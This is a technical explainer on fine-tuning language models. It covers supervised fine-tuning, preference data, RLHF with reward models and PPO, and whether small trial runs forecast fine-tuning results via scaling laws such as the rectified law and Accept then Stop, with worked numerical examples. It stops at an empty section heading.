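# RLHF and direct preference optimisation as fine-tuning methods, and whether small trial runs can predict their results

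## Fine-tuning, preference data and scaling laws

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that has already learned, from a very large body of text, to predict what comes next. Developers use it to make the model fit for a particular job, such as translating documents or answering customers' questions. They can give the model example answers to imitate, which is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or judgements about which of two answers is better, which is preference training. The two main methods of preference training are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO).

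Every fine-tuning run takes computing time, and developers have a great many openly available models to start from, so it would help to predict a run's results before starting it. For SFT, researchers have shown that short runs on a small part of the data can give a usable forecast. It is much less clear whether this also works for preference training.

### What a language model computes

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for". The model in its example gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If we append "all" and run the model again, it gives "the" a probability of 0.77. The probability of a longer continuation is the product of the probabilities at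 each step, so "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. A model writes by repeatedly picking a token and appending it to the text.

Products of hundreds of small numbers are awkward to handle, so training works with logarithms. The cross-entropy loss of an answer of T tokens is

L = −(1/T) × Σ log P(token t | prompt and earlier tokens)

that is, the average of minus the log of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came. For "all the" it is (0.82 + 0.26)/2 = 0.54, and a perfect prediction would score zero. Undoing the logarithm makes such figures easier to read. No Starch Press' *The Craft of Post-Training*, a practitioner's manual, takes as its example a loss that falls from 2.3 to 1.8. This means that the typical probability of the correct token (strictly, the geometric mean) has gone from 10% to about 17%.

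Pre-training lowers this loss on text from the web. The resulting model is good at continuing text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Asked to translate "The small dog" into French, an early GPT model from OpenAI continued the sentence in English: "the small dog crossed the road". SFT corrects this by training on pairs of instructions and answers, such as a Spanish sentence and its English translation. It computes the same loss as before, but only on the tokens of the answer, with the instruction as context, and adjusts the model's weights to lower it. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain in an earlier draft of their book that the instructions serve as additional training data, often a few thousand examples, and that this training costs a small fraction of what pre-training does.

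Researchers can also measure this loss on examples they held back from training. This held-out loss shows how well the model does what SFT trains it to do. It is the same measure in small and large runs, which forecasting depends on.

### What a comparison adds

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of the example answer. Probabilities sum to one, so other answers must become less likely overall, but the loss does not distinguish a harmless alternative from a dangerous one. Preference data supplies that information, which is why Jurafsky and Martin describe it as also teaching a model what not to say.

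A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers and a label that marks one of them as preferred. In a pair adapted from HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, a user has heard that garlic is a great natural antibiotic and asks whether it helps with colds. The preferred answer is "It can be helpful against colds, but may make you stink." The rejected answer is that garlic might be among the best natural antibiotics, so it ought to help. Neither is good medical advice. In another pair from the same dataset, about whether ketchup counts as a smoothie, the preferred answer is plainly false. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that "chosen" means only better than the other answer. A model can still learn from a well-labelled pair in which both answers are wrong.

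Preference data is useful because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Ranking also produces several comparisons at once, so an annotator who ranks four answers to one prompt produces six pairs. Some datasets take their labels from user votes on sites such as Reddit, or from another language model, instead of from paid annotators. In mathematics, a program can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one without human judgement. Human comparisons are still expensive. Lambert's example of a smaller contract with a data vendor is about $500,000, and the buyer should expect to discard a good part of the early batches.

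### From comparisons to scores

To learn from labels like these, one needs some account of how they arise. The usual account is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each answer has a hidden score r, its reward, and that

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r_a − r_b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. It follows from the assumption that the difference in scores equals the logarithm of the odds that a wins, log(P/(1 − P)) = r_a − r_b. Solving for P gives the formula above. Suppose the cautious garlic answer scores 2 and the rash one scores 1. The difference is 1, so the odds are e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1. The model therefore predicts that annotators will pick the cautious answer 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

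Fitting means finding scores that make the known labels likely, by minimising −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). With the scores just given, this loss is 0.31 if the annotator picked the cautious answer and 1.31 if the annotator picked the other.

Only the difference between scores matters. Scores of 102 and 101 would predict the same 73%, so a reward has no natural zero, and raw scores from separately fitted models are not directly comparable. The formula also implies a consistent ranking. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of preference-training methods, notes that real preferences break the formula's assumptions. People can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because a different quality of the answers decides each comparison. Annotators also disagree. A preference rate of 73% might mean that everyone leans mildly towards the cautious answer, or that 73 people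 in 100 firmly want it and 27 firmly do not. The two cases look the same in pairwise labels that don't record who gave them. *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture accompanying Lambert's *RLHF Book*, adds that preferences drift during labelling and depend on how the question is framed. Standard RLHF and DPO both rely on Bradley–Terry, so they inherit these problems.

### The policy and its reference model

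Preference training uses terms from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Here the policy, π(y|x), is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over answers y to a prompt x. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, usually after SFT.

The frozen copy is needed because there is much less preference data than earlier training data. Jurafsky and Martin warn that a model trained only to pursue high rewards will typically forget what it learned in pre-training. Raheja and Pochhi note that, without a constraint, the policy that maximises expected reward puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer. The model would then always give the cautious garlic answer, although only 73% of annotators prefer it.

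What holds the policy back is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far its distribution has moved from the reference model's:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) × log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), summed over all answers y

Suppose that only the two garlic answers exist and that the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. If training raises the policy's probability for the cautious answer to 0.8 and lowers the other to 0.2, the divergence is 0.8 × log(1.6) + 0.2 × log(0.4), or about 0.19 with natural logarithms. If the policy had not moved, the divergence would be zero. If the reference model had instead given the cautious answer a probability of only 0.01, the same final policy would have a divergence of about 3.19, more than sixteen times as much. The penalty is therefore much larger for shifts towards answers that the reference model would almost never have given than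 for shifts among answers that were already likely. The measure is not strictly a distance, because it is not symmetric (swapping the two distributions in the first example gives 0.22). Real prompts have too many possible answers to compute the full sum, so practitioners estimate it by sampling answers from the policy and averaging the log ratio.

RLHF and DPO optimise the same trade-off between reward and divergence. RLHF first fits a reward model to the preference pairs and then trains the policy to score well on it, while DPO trains the policy directly on the pairs.

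### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's performance from its size, its training data or the computation spent on it. With the model fixed and only the number of training examples D free to vary, a common form is the power law

L = B/D^β + E

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. B/D^β is the part that more data can remove, and β sets how quickly that part shrinks as D grows. (Papers on preference training also use β for the weight of the KL penalty, which is unrelated.) If E is zero, taking logarithms gives log L = log B − β log D, which is a straight line with slope −β when both axes are logarithmic. If E is small compared with B/D^β, the line is nearly straight. Forecasting the loss at full size therefore takes little compute, because one can fit the line to a few small runs and extend it.

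A numerical example shows how small E must be. If B = 20 and β = 0.25, each sixteenfold increase in data halves the removable part of the loss.

| Examples D | Loss if E = 0 | Loss if E = 1 | Straight-line forecast from the first two losses with E = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 625 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 160,000 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.80 |
| 2,560,000 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.08 |
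| 40,960,000 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.65 |

The forecast is tolerable one step ahead, but by the last row the predicted loss is below 1, which no amount of data could achieve.

Such extrapolation has a good record in pre-training. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, cite OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which describes predictions made with as little as a ten-thousandth of the full run's computation. Fine-tuning is harder to predict because, with few examples, the curve bends the other way, falling slowly at first and then faster. The power law above cannot reproduce that bend, so Lin and colleagues' rectified scaling law adds a term that can.

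### Two kinds of selection

"Selection with limited data" can mean choosing which pre-trained model to fine-tune on a fixed dataset or choosing which examples to keep for a fixed model, and the two problems call for different methods. Lin and colleagues study the first, model selection. Given a set of candidate models and a random fraction γ of the full dataset, they aim to score each candidate so that the best score goes to the model with the lowest loss after fine-tuning on the full dataset. They call γ the data budget ratio and take it as low as 1/512. The manual from No Starch Press addresses the second, data selection, when it argues that a thousand curated examples can beat 10,000 mediocre ones.

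The meaning of "limited" also differs, because in Lin and colleagues' problem the full dataset exists and only the trial runs are short of data. Their largest fine-tuning runs used 1,638,400 examples, and 1/512 of that is 3,200. At the same ratio, a practitioner with only 3,200 examples in total would have six for trial runs, which is too few to fit a curve. The two kinds of selection also can't be combined freely. A forecast assumes that the trial sample resembles the full dataset, so someone who curates the sample but then trains on the uncurated whole is extrapolating from a curve fitted to different data. Lambert reports that preference pairs work best when their answers come from the model being trained or a close relative, so one fixed set of pairs may favour some candidates over others.

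Small SFT runs can forecast large ones well enough to choose between models, but Lin and colleagues worked only with SFT that updates every weight. They left open whether their approach carries over to RLHF, for which they also cite the DPO paper, or to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the weights and trains a small correction to them.

The power law may not hold for preference training, because it applies to a quantity that falls smoothly as data grows, and it is not obvious that the quantity people care about does. The loss on held-out preference pairs measures agreement with annotators about existing answers, whereas a user receives new answers written by the policy. A longer run on more pairs may also move the policy further from its reference model, so that a small run and a large one differ in KL divergence as well as in dataset size D.

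## Choosing a model to fine-tune from a small sample of the data

The simplest ways to choose a model for fine-tuning are to take the largest candidate, the one that does best on the task before fine-tuning ("zero-shot"), or the one that does best after training on a small sample. Lin and colleagues compared all three with forecasts from a scaling law. They took 30 openly available models of roughly 100 million to 7 billion parameters and fine-tuned each on three tasks: translating English into Chinese (WMT19), writing headlines for news articles (Gigaword) and following a mixture of written instructions (FLAN). For each task they drew random subsets that doubled in size from 200 to 1,638,400 examples. They searched for a good learning rate and batch size, repeated each run three times and measured the loss on held-out examples. The experiments took about 20,000 GPU hours.

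Two of the translation results show how the simple methods go wrong. GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, and OPT-6.7B has 54 times as many. The two models split text into tokens in nearly the same way, so their losses are comparable.

| Training examples | Loss of GPT-2 | Loss of OPT-6.7B |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.08 | 1.99 |
| 3,200 | 2.76 | 1.96 |
| 25,600 | 1.97 | 1.88 |
| 51,200 | 1.71 | 1.86 |
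| 204,800 | 1.30 | 1.81 |
| 1,638,400 | 0.93 | 1.74 |

OPT-6.7B is larger than GPT-2, has a lower loss before any fine-tuning (2.26 against 3.40) and is still ahead after 25,600 examples, so all three methods rank it higher. GPT-2 then overtakes it and finishes with little more than half its loss. The training recipe may partly explain this, because OPT-350M, a much smaller model from the same family as OPT-6.7B, finishes with a loss of 0.88. If so, the result of a trial run depends on the recipe as well as the model, and a developer who changes the recipe for the full run cannot rely on the forecast.

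### The flat start of the curve

GPT-2's loss falls slowly at first as the fine-tuning dataset grows. On FLAN, going from 200 examples to 400 lowers it by 2%, while going from 51,200 to 102,400 lowers it by 10%. On a log-log plot, the curve starts nearly flat, bends downwards and then runs almost straight. Lin and colleagues call the flat part the pre-power phase and the straight part the power phase. The pre-power phase had hardly been noticed in pre-training research because even the smallest datasets used there were too large to show it. Fine-tuning datasets often have only hundreds or thousands of examples, so a trial run can easily fall within this phase.

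Models leave the pre-power phase sooner if they are stronger or the task is easier. Almost all the models had left it by the time their loss was below 2.2. Nobody has explained why the threshold is 2.2, but a loss above it is a useful warning that extrapolation may be unreliable.

The older law, L = B/D^β + E, cannot produce this shape. On logarithmic axes its slope is −β multiplied by the share of the loss that more data could still remove, which is (B/D^β)/(B/D^β + E). More data always makes that share smaller. The curve is therefore steepest at the very beginning and can only flatten afterwards, whatever values B, β and E take. (Some versions of the law raise the whole right-hand side to a power α. That multiplies every slope by the same constant and does not help.)

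### The rectified law

Lin and colleagues add one term to the denominator:

L(D) = B/(D_l + D^β) + E

D_l is called the pre-learned data size because pre-training has already taught the model something about the task, as if it had seen some of the examples. With no fine-tuning data, the loss is B/D_l + E. While D^β is small compared with D_l, new examples add little to what the model already knows, and the curve stays flat. Once D^β is much larger, D_l has little effect and the curve follows the older power law. The name is slightly misleading because D_l is on the scale of D^β, not D. If β is 0.5, a D_l of 50 corresponds to 2,500 examples.

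Two invented models both have β = 0.5 and D_l = 50. Model A has B = 60 and E = 1.3. Model B has B = 100 and E = 1.0, so its loss starts higher but has a lower floor.

| Training examples | Loss of model A | Loss of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 3.00 |
| 400 | 2.16 | 2.43 |
| 1,600 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| 6,400 | 1.76 | 1.77 |
| 25,600 | 1.59 | 1.48 |
| 102,400 | 1.46 | 1.27 |
| 1,638,400 | 1.35 | 1.08 |

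Model A has a clearly lower loss than model B at 400 examples. The curves cross where 60/(50 + √D) + 1.3 = 100/(50 + √D) + 1.0, which gives 50 + √D = 133.3 and D of about 6,900. The bend is visible in model B's column, where quadrupling the data cuts the loss by 13% starting from 400 examples, 17% from 6,400 and 14% from 25,600. The curve is steepest at D = (D_l² + B × D_l/E)^(1/(2β)), which is about 4,800 examples for model A and 7,500 for model B.

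Across the 30 models and three tasks, the rectified law misses the measured losses by an average of 0.007 on a logarithmic scale, or a little under 1%, compared with 0.036 for the older law. Both laws have four adjustable parameters, so the improvement does not come from adding parameters. The size of the improvement varies widely. For GPT-2 on FLAN the error drops from 0.070 to 0.008, while for OPT-6.7B, which had left the flat phase before the smallest subset, it stays at 0.003. These figures measure how well each law fits the data used to calibrate it, which is easier than forecasting new points.

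Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, tested the formula on newer models and a different measure. They trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on between 100,000 and 7.4 million machine-written mathematics problems, and recorded the error rate on MATH, a set of competition problems. The rectified law fitted the results and the plain power law did not. Curves fitted to smaller runs also correctly forecast the error rates of the two larger models at 7.4 million examples (40.0% and 28.7%). This was a fairly easy test, because the next largest run had 3.2 million examples. Qin and colleagues then extended the curves to a trillion tokens, although their largest run had used only 4.5 billion. At a trillion tokens, the curves predict a lower error rate for the 3-billion model than for the 8-billion one. That might be true, but a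 small error in either fitted floor would be enough to reverse the order.

The good fit does not establish the story about pre-learned data. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, work on models trained from scratch, which have learned nothing beforehand, and object to the standard law because it predicts an infinite loss as the data shrink to nothing. Real losses have a ceiling L₀, the loss of a model that guesses blindly. Their replacement is

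L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h)

where h adds up separate terms for too small a model, too little training and overfitting. If we keep only the training term and assume a single pass through the data, then h = b/D^β and the formula becomes (L₀ − E) × b/(b + D^β) + E. This is exactly the rectified law, with D_l = b and B = (L₀ − E) × b. So any curve of this kind that starts from a finite loss and ends in a power law will have a flat beginning. D_l may reflect knowledge from pre-training, but its appearance in a successful fit is not evidence that it does.

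Pre-training can also enter a scaling law without producing a bend. In *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Barnett (2024) fitted L = (A/p^α + G)/f^β + E, where p is the number of pre-training steps, f is the amount of fine-tuning data and G is a "transfer gap" that no amount of pre-training closes. For one fixed model the term in brackets is constant, which leaves the older power law. Across Barnett's 750 runs with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the fitted β ranged from 0.06 on mathematics papers to 0.23 on a cat's genome. A curve fitted on one task is therefore a poor guide to the next, and a developer has to make new trial runs for each.

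### Accept then Stop

Lin and colleagues use the rectified law only as a guide to which points to trust, because fitting it directly to a few small runs can give a poor forecast of the loss at full size. Repeatedly halving a trial sample of 3,200 examples down to 200 gives only five points for four unknowns, and small errors in those points can change the forecast a lot. For each candidate model, their algorithm, Accept then Stop, discards the flat phase and fits a straight line to the power phase.

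1. Fine-tune the model on the whole trial sample. Record the logarithm of the sample size and the logarithm of the held-out loss.
2. Draw a random half of the sample, fine-tune the original model on that, and record the result. Repeat until there are three points.
3. Fit a straight line to the points accepted so far, and compute σ, the standard deviation of their distances from it.
4. Halve the sample again, fine-tune, and see how far the new point lies from the line. If the distance is at most 5σ, accept the point and go back to step 3. If it is more, discard the point and stop, on the assumption that the flat phase has begun.
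5. Extend the line to the size of the full dataset and read off the predicted loss.

The developer then fine-tunes the model with the lowest predicted loss on all the data.

Suppose the candidates are models A and B, the full dataset has 1,638,400 examples and the trial sample has 3,200. At 800, 1,600 and 3,200 examples, model A's losses are 2.07, 1.97 and 1.86, and model B's are 2.28, 2.11 and 1.94. The point at 400 lies at least 8σ from the line for both models, so the algorithm stops there. Extending the two lines to the full dataset gives predicted losses of 1.17 for A and 0.94 for B, while the true values are 1.35 and 1.08. Both predictions are too low because a straight line doesn't include the floor E, but they correctly rank B ahead of A, whereas comparing the losses at 3,200 examples would have led to choosing A.

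The repeated halving takes little compute, because training compute is roughly proportional to model size times the number of examples, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … stays below 2. Accept then Stop therefore uses less than 2γ times the compute of fine-tuning every candidate on all the data, where γ is the data budget ratio. At γ = 1/512 that is less than 1/256. The claimed saving of "hundreds of times" comes from this figure, which covers only the choice of model. With 30 candidates of equal size, choosing takes about 0.12 of the compute of a full run, and the developer must then make one full run with the winner. The total is about 1.12 full runs instead of 30, a saving of about 27 times.

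### How well the forecasts choose

Lin and colleagues judge each method in two ways. One is the Pearson correlation between its scores and the models' actual performance after full fine-tuning, where 100% is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. These are the correlations at the smallest budget, 1/512, in per cent:

| Method | FLAN | WMT19 | Gigaword | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept then Stop | 45.6 | 61.5 | 91.0 | 66.0 |
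| Fitting the whole rectified law | 36.8 | 61.5 | 78.5 | 58.9 |
| Fitting the older law | 20.7 | 56.5 | 79.3 | 52.1 |
| Loss after training on the sample ("SubTuning") | 16.4 | 34.5 | 64.8 | 38.6 |
| Model size | −20.9 | 36.0 | −24.4 | −3.1 |
| Zero-shot performance | −10.7 | 7.1 | −49.2 | −17.6 |

The paper's text lists zero-shot performance as the second-best of the four main methods, with an average of 38.6%. Its table gives that average to SubTuning and shows a negative average for zero-shot performance. A reader who relied on the text would think that testing models before training helps predict their final ranking, but on headline writing, higher zero-shot scores were strongly associated with lower final rankings.

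The older law has the wrong shape but still beats SubTuning by 13.5 points. This means about half of Accept then Stop's advantage over SubTuning comes from extrapolating at all, and the rest comes from handling the flat phase better.

A developer needs one good model rather than a correct ranking of all thirty, so the other measure, relative accuracy, scores the chosen model's final loss from 0% (the worst candidate) to 100% (the best). With 1/512 of the data, Accept then Stop averages 94.6%, zero-shot performance 80.3% and SubTuning 76.7%. On FLAN, the model chosen using Accept then Stop had a final loss of 1.544, compared with 1.513 for the best candidate. The model chosen using SubTuning, OPT-6.7B, ended at 1.697. The difference between the methods shrinks with more data, and SubTuning averages 93.3% with 1/8 of it.

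Moderate changes to the number of starting points or the 5σ threshold made little difference to the results. Accept then Stop also kept its lead when Lin and colleagues limited the candidates to models under 2 billion, 1.4 billion or 700 million parameters, as a developer with little memory would have to. At a budget of 1/512, testing only the largest model in each family led to equally good or slightly better choices with less computation, even though the largest model is not always the best in its family, as OPT-6.7B shows.

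The translation results need more caution because the loss is an average per token, and the candidates do not all divide text into tokens in the same way. T5-base, which both Accept then Stop and SubTuning chose at 1/512, finished with a loss of 0.575, compared with 1.941 for mT5-large, which was pre-trained on 101 languages. T5-base is unlikely to have become so much better at Chinese. Its vocabulary was built for English, French, German and Romanian, so most Chinese characters probably turn into the same "unknown" token, which is very easy to predict but useless as a translation. Because a method can forecast the loss accurately and still choose a bad model, a developer comparing models from different families should also score the answers the models produce.

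### Later methods and tests

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LENSLLM*, keep the rectified law but replace the constant D_l with an estimate of the error that would remain after a given number of training steps. They calculate this estimate from the model's neural tangent kernel, a matrix that describes how a small weight update made for one example changes the model's output on another. The substitution is hard to interpret. Increasing either term lowers the predicted loss if B stays the same, but a larger D_l meant that the model already knew more, whereas a larger remaining error should mean that it knows less.

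The predictions are nevertheless much closer in their tests, which covered 14 of the models that Lin and colleagues had used, with a text collection called Wikitext in place of WMT19. The typical error of the predicted loss was between 0.02 and 0.04, against 0.09 to 0.15 for the rectified law. The gain in choosing models was much smaller:

| Correlation with final performance (%) | FLAN | Wikitext | Gigaword |
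|---|---|---|---|
| LensLLM | 78.4 | 82.6 | 85.8 |
| Rectified law | 75.2 | 80.3 | 83.5 |
| SubTuning | 70.5 | 75.4 | 77.9 |

An error that shifts every model's forecast by a similar amount does not change the ranking, which may be why a several-fold improvement in predicted loss raises the correlation by only two or three points. SubTuning also trails by much less here than in the earlier experiment at 1/512, but the table gives no data budget, so the two sets of numbers are not directly comparable. The saving in computation is at most 88.5% of what fine-tuning every candidate in full would take, far below the hundreds-fold saving claimed for Accept then Stop.

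Zeng and colleagues also try to explain the two phases with an upper bound on the loss. The bound may be correct, but it does not explain why the curve starts flat. One of its terms shrinks as n^(−3/4), where n is the number of examples, and another shrinks as a different power of n. They assign the early phase to one term and the later phase to the other. But on logarithmic axes, a sum of shrinking powers is steepest at the start and then flattens, which is the same property that ruled out the older law.

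These comparisons come from the group that designed the method, and work by others bears on the question less directly. *DaMoC* (Huang, Wei and Wang, 2025) confirms on newer models that performance before training is a poor guide to performance after it. Among eight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, Llama3.1-8B came last on medical questions without fine-tuning and second after it. Putting one or two worked examples in the prompt did not make the ranking reliable. Huang and colleagues also tried to pick the best model by fine-tuning on a reduced dataset, without extrapolating, and made more wrong choices when they kept only 5% of the data. That fits the results for SubTuning. A wrong choice would have made little difference on the medical questions, where final scores ranged only from 0.590 to 0.606. The 30 older models differed far more, so results on them may overstate the value of a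 good selection method for today's closely matched models.

*TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a training run's final score from its first 100 steps instead of from a series of smaller datasets. A separate program, trained on past runs, predicts the score from the early behaviour of the loss and measurements of the data, such as repetition and length. On 370 new runs with one 7-billion-parameter model, 95.1% of the forecasts were within three percentage points of the true score. However, the method is meant for choosing which dataset and settings are worth a full run for a given model, rather than the model itself. Its predictor also has to learn from a large collection of finished runs, which a developer starting on a first project does not have.

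Evidence on the fine-tuning curve is still limited. *Spend Less, Fit Better* (2026), a study of how to fit scaling laws with fewer experiments, left the law for supervised fine-tuning out of its benchmark because there was too little data for it.

### Where the method fails

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that Accept then Stop performs worse when the budget is so small that every point lies in the pre-power phase. For example, if we apply the algorithm to their published translation losses up to 3,200 examples, it predicts a final loss of 2.07 for GPT-2 and 1.88 for OPT-6.7B, and so selects the wrong model. GPT-2's actual final loss was 0.93. Its curve had barely begun to bend at 3,200 examples, so a straight line through the flat part misses the steep fall that follows.

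With a trial sample of 25,600 examples, or 1/64 of the data, the same procedure predicts 1.02 for GPT-2 and 1.70 for OPT-6.7B. It now correctly selects GPT-2, although GPT-2 still performs slightly worse than OPT-6.7B at that sample size.

Lin and colleagues suggest using the distances from the line to tell which phase a model is in, but that would not have helped here. With the smaller sample, the algorithm accepts GPT-2's points from 3,200 down to 400 examples and rejects the one at 200, just as it would if it had found the boundary between the phases. The 2.2 rule of thumb is more useful in this case, because GPT-2's loss of 2.76 at 3,200 examples suggests that it was too early to extrapolate. A developer who sees a loss this high should enlarge the trial sample or treat that model's forecast as unknown, instead of ranking the model last.

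All of the above concerns supervised fine-tuning of every weight, with limits only on data and memory. Changing the fine-tuning method can change the ranking of models as well as the curve. In the medical test by Huang and colleagues, Phi-3-small ranked first of eight after full fine-tuning and last after LoRA, although the eight LoRA scores were so close that chance may explain some of this. RLHF differs more from supervised fine-tuning, because the policy learns from answers it generates during training. Halving the number of preference pairs does not halve the amount of text it learns from, so it is not obvious what D in the formula should count.

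## Fine-tuning with RLHF

In RLHF, a developer starts from an SFT model, collects comparisons between answers, trains a reward model on those comparisons, and then trains the policy to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The last step needs prompts but no human labels, because the policy writes the answers and the reward model scores them. A run therefore has three amounts of data (comparisons, prompts and sampled answers), and a forecaster has to specify which of them vary.

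### Origins

The method began with simulated robots and video games. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of an agent's behaviour and asked which was better. They fitted a reward function to the answers with the Bradley–Terry model and trained the agent to maximise that reward. With 700 comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. A one-legged robot also learned to do backflips, which are easy to recognise but hard to describe in a formula, from 900 comparisons collected in less than an hour.

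In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, using 64,832 comparisons. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had received only SFT. Longer summaries explained part of the gain. The reinforcement learning took a lot of compute, about 320 GPU-days for a model of 6.7 billion parameters.

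In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended this to general instructions and called the resulting models InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote answers and ranked the models' outputs. Training used about 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. The contractors preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. These figures overstate RLHF's contribution, because GPT-3 had no SFT either, and SFT alone produced a good part of the improvement.

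### The starting model and the comparisons

The choice of SFT model already raises a problem for forecasting. Lin and colleagues' method predicts loss on held-out examples, but the model with the lowest held-out loss was not the one Ouyang and colleagues wanted for RLHF. Their held-out loss stopped improving after one pass through the SFT data, but they trained for 16 passes because reward-model scores and human ratings continued to rise. They picked the final SFT model by its reward-model score.

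The developer then samples answers, mostly from the SFT model, and asks people to compare them. The InstructGPT contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. Across 33,000 prompts, that is between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, but pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they processed all the pairs from each prompt together instead, which solved the problem. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of how much preference data a project has.

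### Training the reward model

The reward model usually starts as a copy of the SFT model. The developer replaces the final layer, which produces token probabilities, with one that produces a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and answer y. Training then lowers the Bradley–Terry loss, −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), over all the pairs.

Suppose the chosen answer scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model gives the chosen answer a 0.69 probability of winning, and the loss is 0.37. The gradient on each score has a magnitude of one minus that probability, or 0.31. It would be only 0.05 if the difference were 3, so training concentrates on the pairs that the model ranks wrongly or scores close together.

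The reward model can be smaller than the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy, because it saved computation and training a larger one could be unstable. The reward model's accuracy is modest. When the researchers held out one group of contractors at a time, reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors in the training data and 69.6% of those made by the held-out group. The contractors agreed with each other only 73% of the time, so there was little room to do better.

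A reward model can have high accuracy and still be systematically biased. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to make small edits that improved a summary. When the improved version was also shorter, their larger reward model gave it the higher score 62.6% of the time, while human judges chose it 76.4% of the time. This bias towards longer summaries does little harm when the model ranks ordinary summaries, but it matters more once training optimises summaries for the highest score.

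### Reward minus divergence

The policy's objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E is the average over prompts and over answers sampled from the policy, and β sets the price of moving away from the reference model. For one sampled answer, the penalised reward is r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). Suppose β is 0.1 and the policy has become 20 times as likely as the reference model to give an answer that scores 1.2. The penalty is 0.1 × log 20 = 0.30, which leaves 0.90. An answer that scores 1.0 and is no more likely than before has no penalty, so it now counts as the better one. (The policy that maximises this objective has an exact formula, which is the starting point of DPO.)

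Stiennon and colleagues point out that the penalty both stops the policy from settling on a single answer and keeps its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, in practice, the reward arrives once, at the end of the answer, while the penalty is spread over the tokens. InstructGPT's objective had another term that rewarded the policy for predicting ordinary pre-training text. Without this term, the policy got worse at some standard tests, such as reading comprehension and translation.

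The effect of β depends on the scale of the reward model's scores. If one reward model's scores spread ten times as widely as another's, the same β makes the penalty ten times weaker relative to the scores.

### PPO

Sampling a token is a discrete choice, so the developer cannot directly follow the gradient of the reward back through the text into the policy's weights. Policy-gradient methods instead sample answers, then raise the probability of tokens in answers that turned out better than expected and lower it for tokens in answers that turned out worse. The advantage, A, is the actual result minus the expected one. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the expectation comes from a value model, a second network that predicts the eventual reward from the prompt and the answer so far. If it predicts 0.8 and the answer receives a reward of 1.2, the advantage is roughly 0.4.

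One round of PPO goes as follows.

1. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, and the program stores the probability of each token.
2. The reward model scores the answers, and the program subtracts the KL penalty.
3. The value model's predictions turn these rewards into an advantage for each token.
4. The policy takes several small training steps on the batch, while the value model trains to reduce its squared prediction error.
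5. The program discards the answers, and the updated policy writes new ones.

Reusing a batch for several steps saves computation, but the policy can then move too far on the strength of a few answers. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, limit this by clipping. Let ρ be the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the answer was written. For each token, PPO maximises

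min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where clip forces ρ into the given range and ε is typically 0.2. If A is 1 and ρ has risen to 1.3, the expression equals 1.2 and no longer depends on ρ, so there is nothing to gain from raising the probability further. If A is −1 and ρ has risen to 1.3, the clipped term is −1.2 but the minimum picks −1.3, which still depends on ρ. Training can therefore always undo a step in the wrong direction. On seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with no limit on the update.

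Clipping limits how far the policy moves in one round, but small changes over many rounds can still add up to a large one. The KL penalty applies to the policy's total distance from the reference model.

### GRPO

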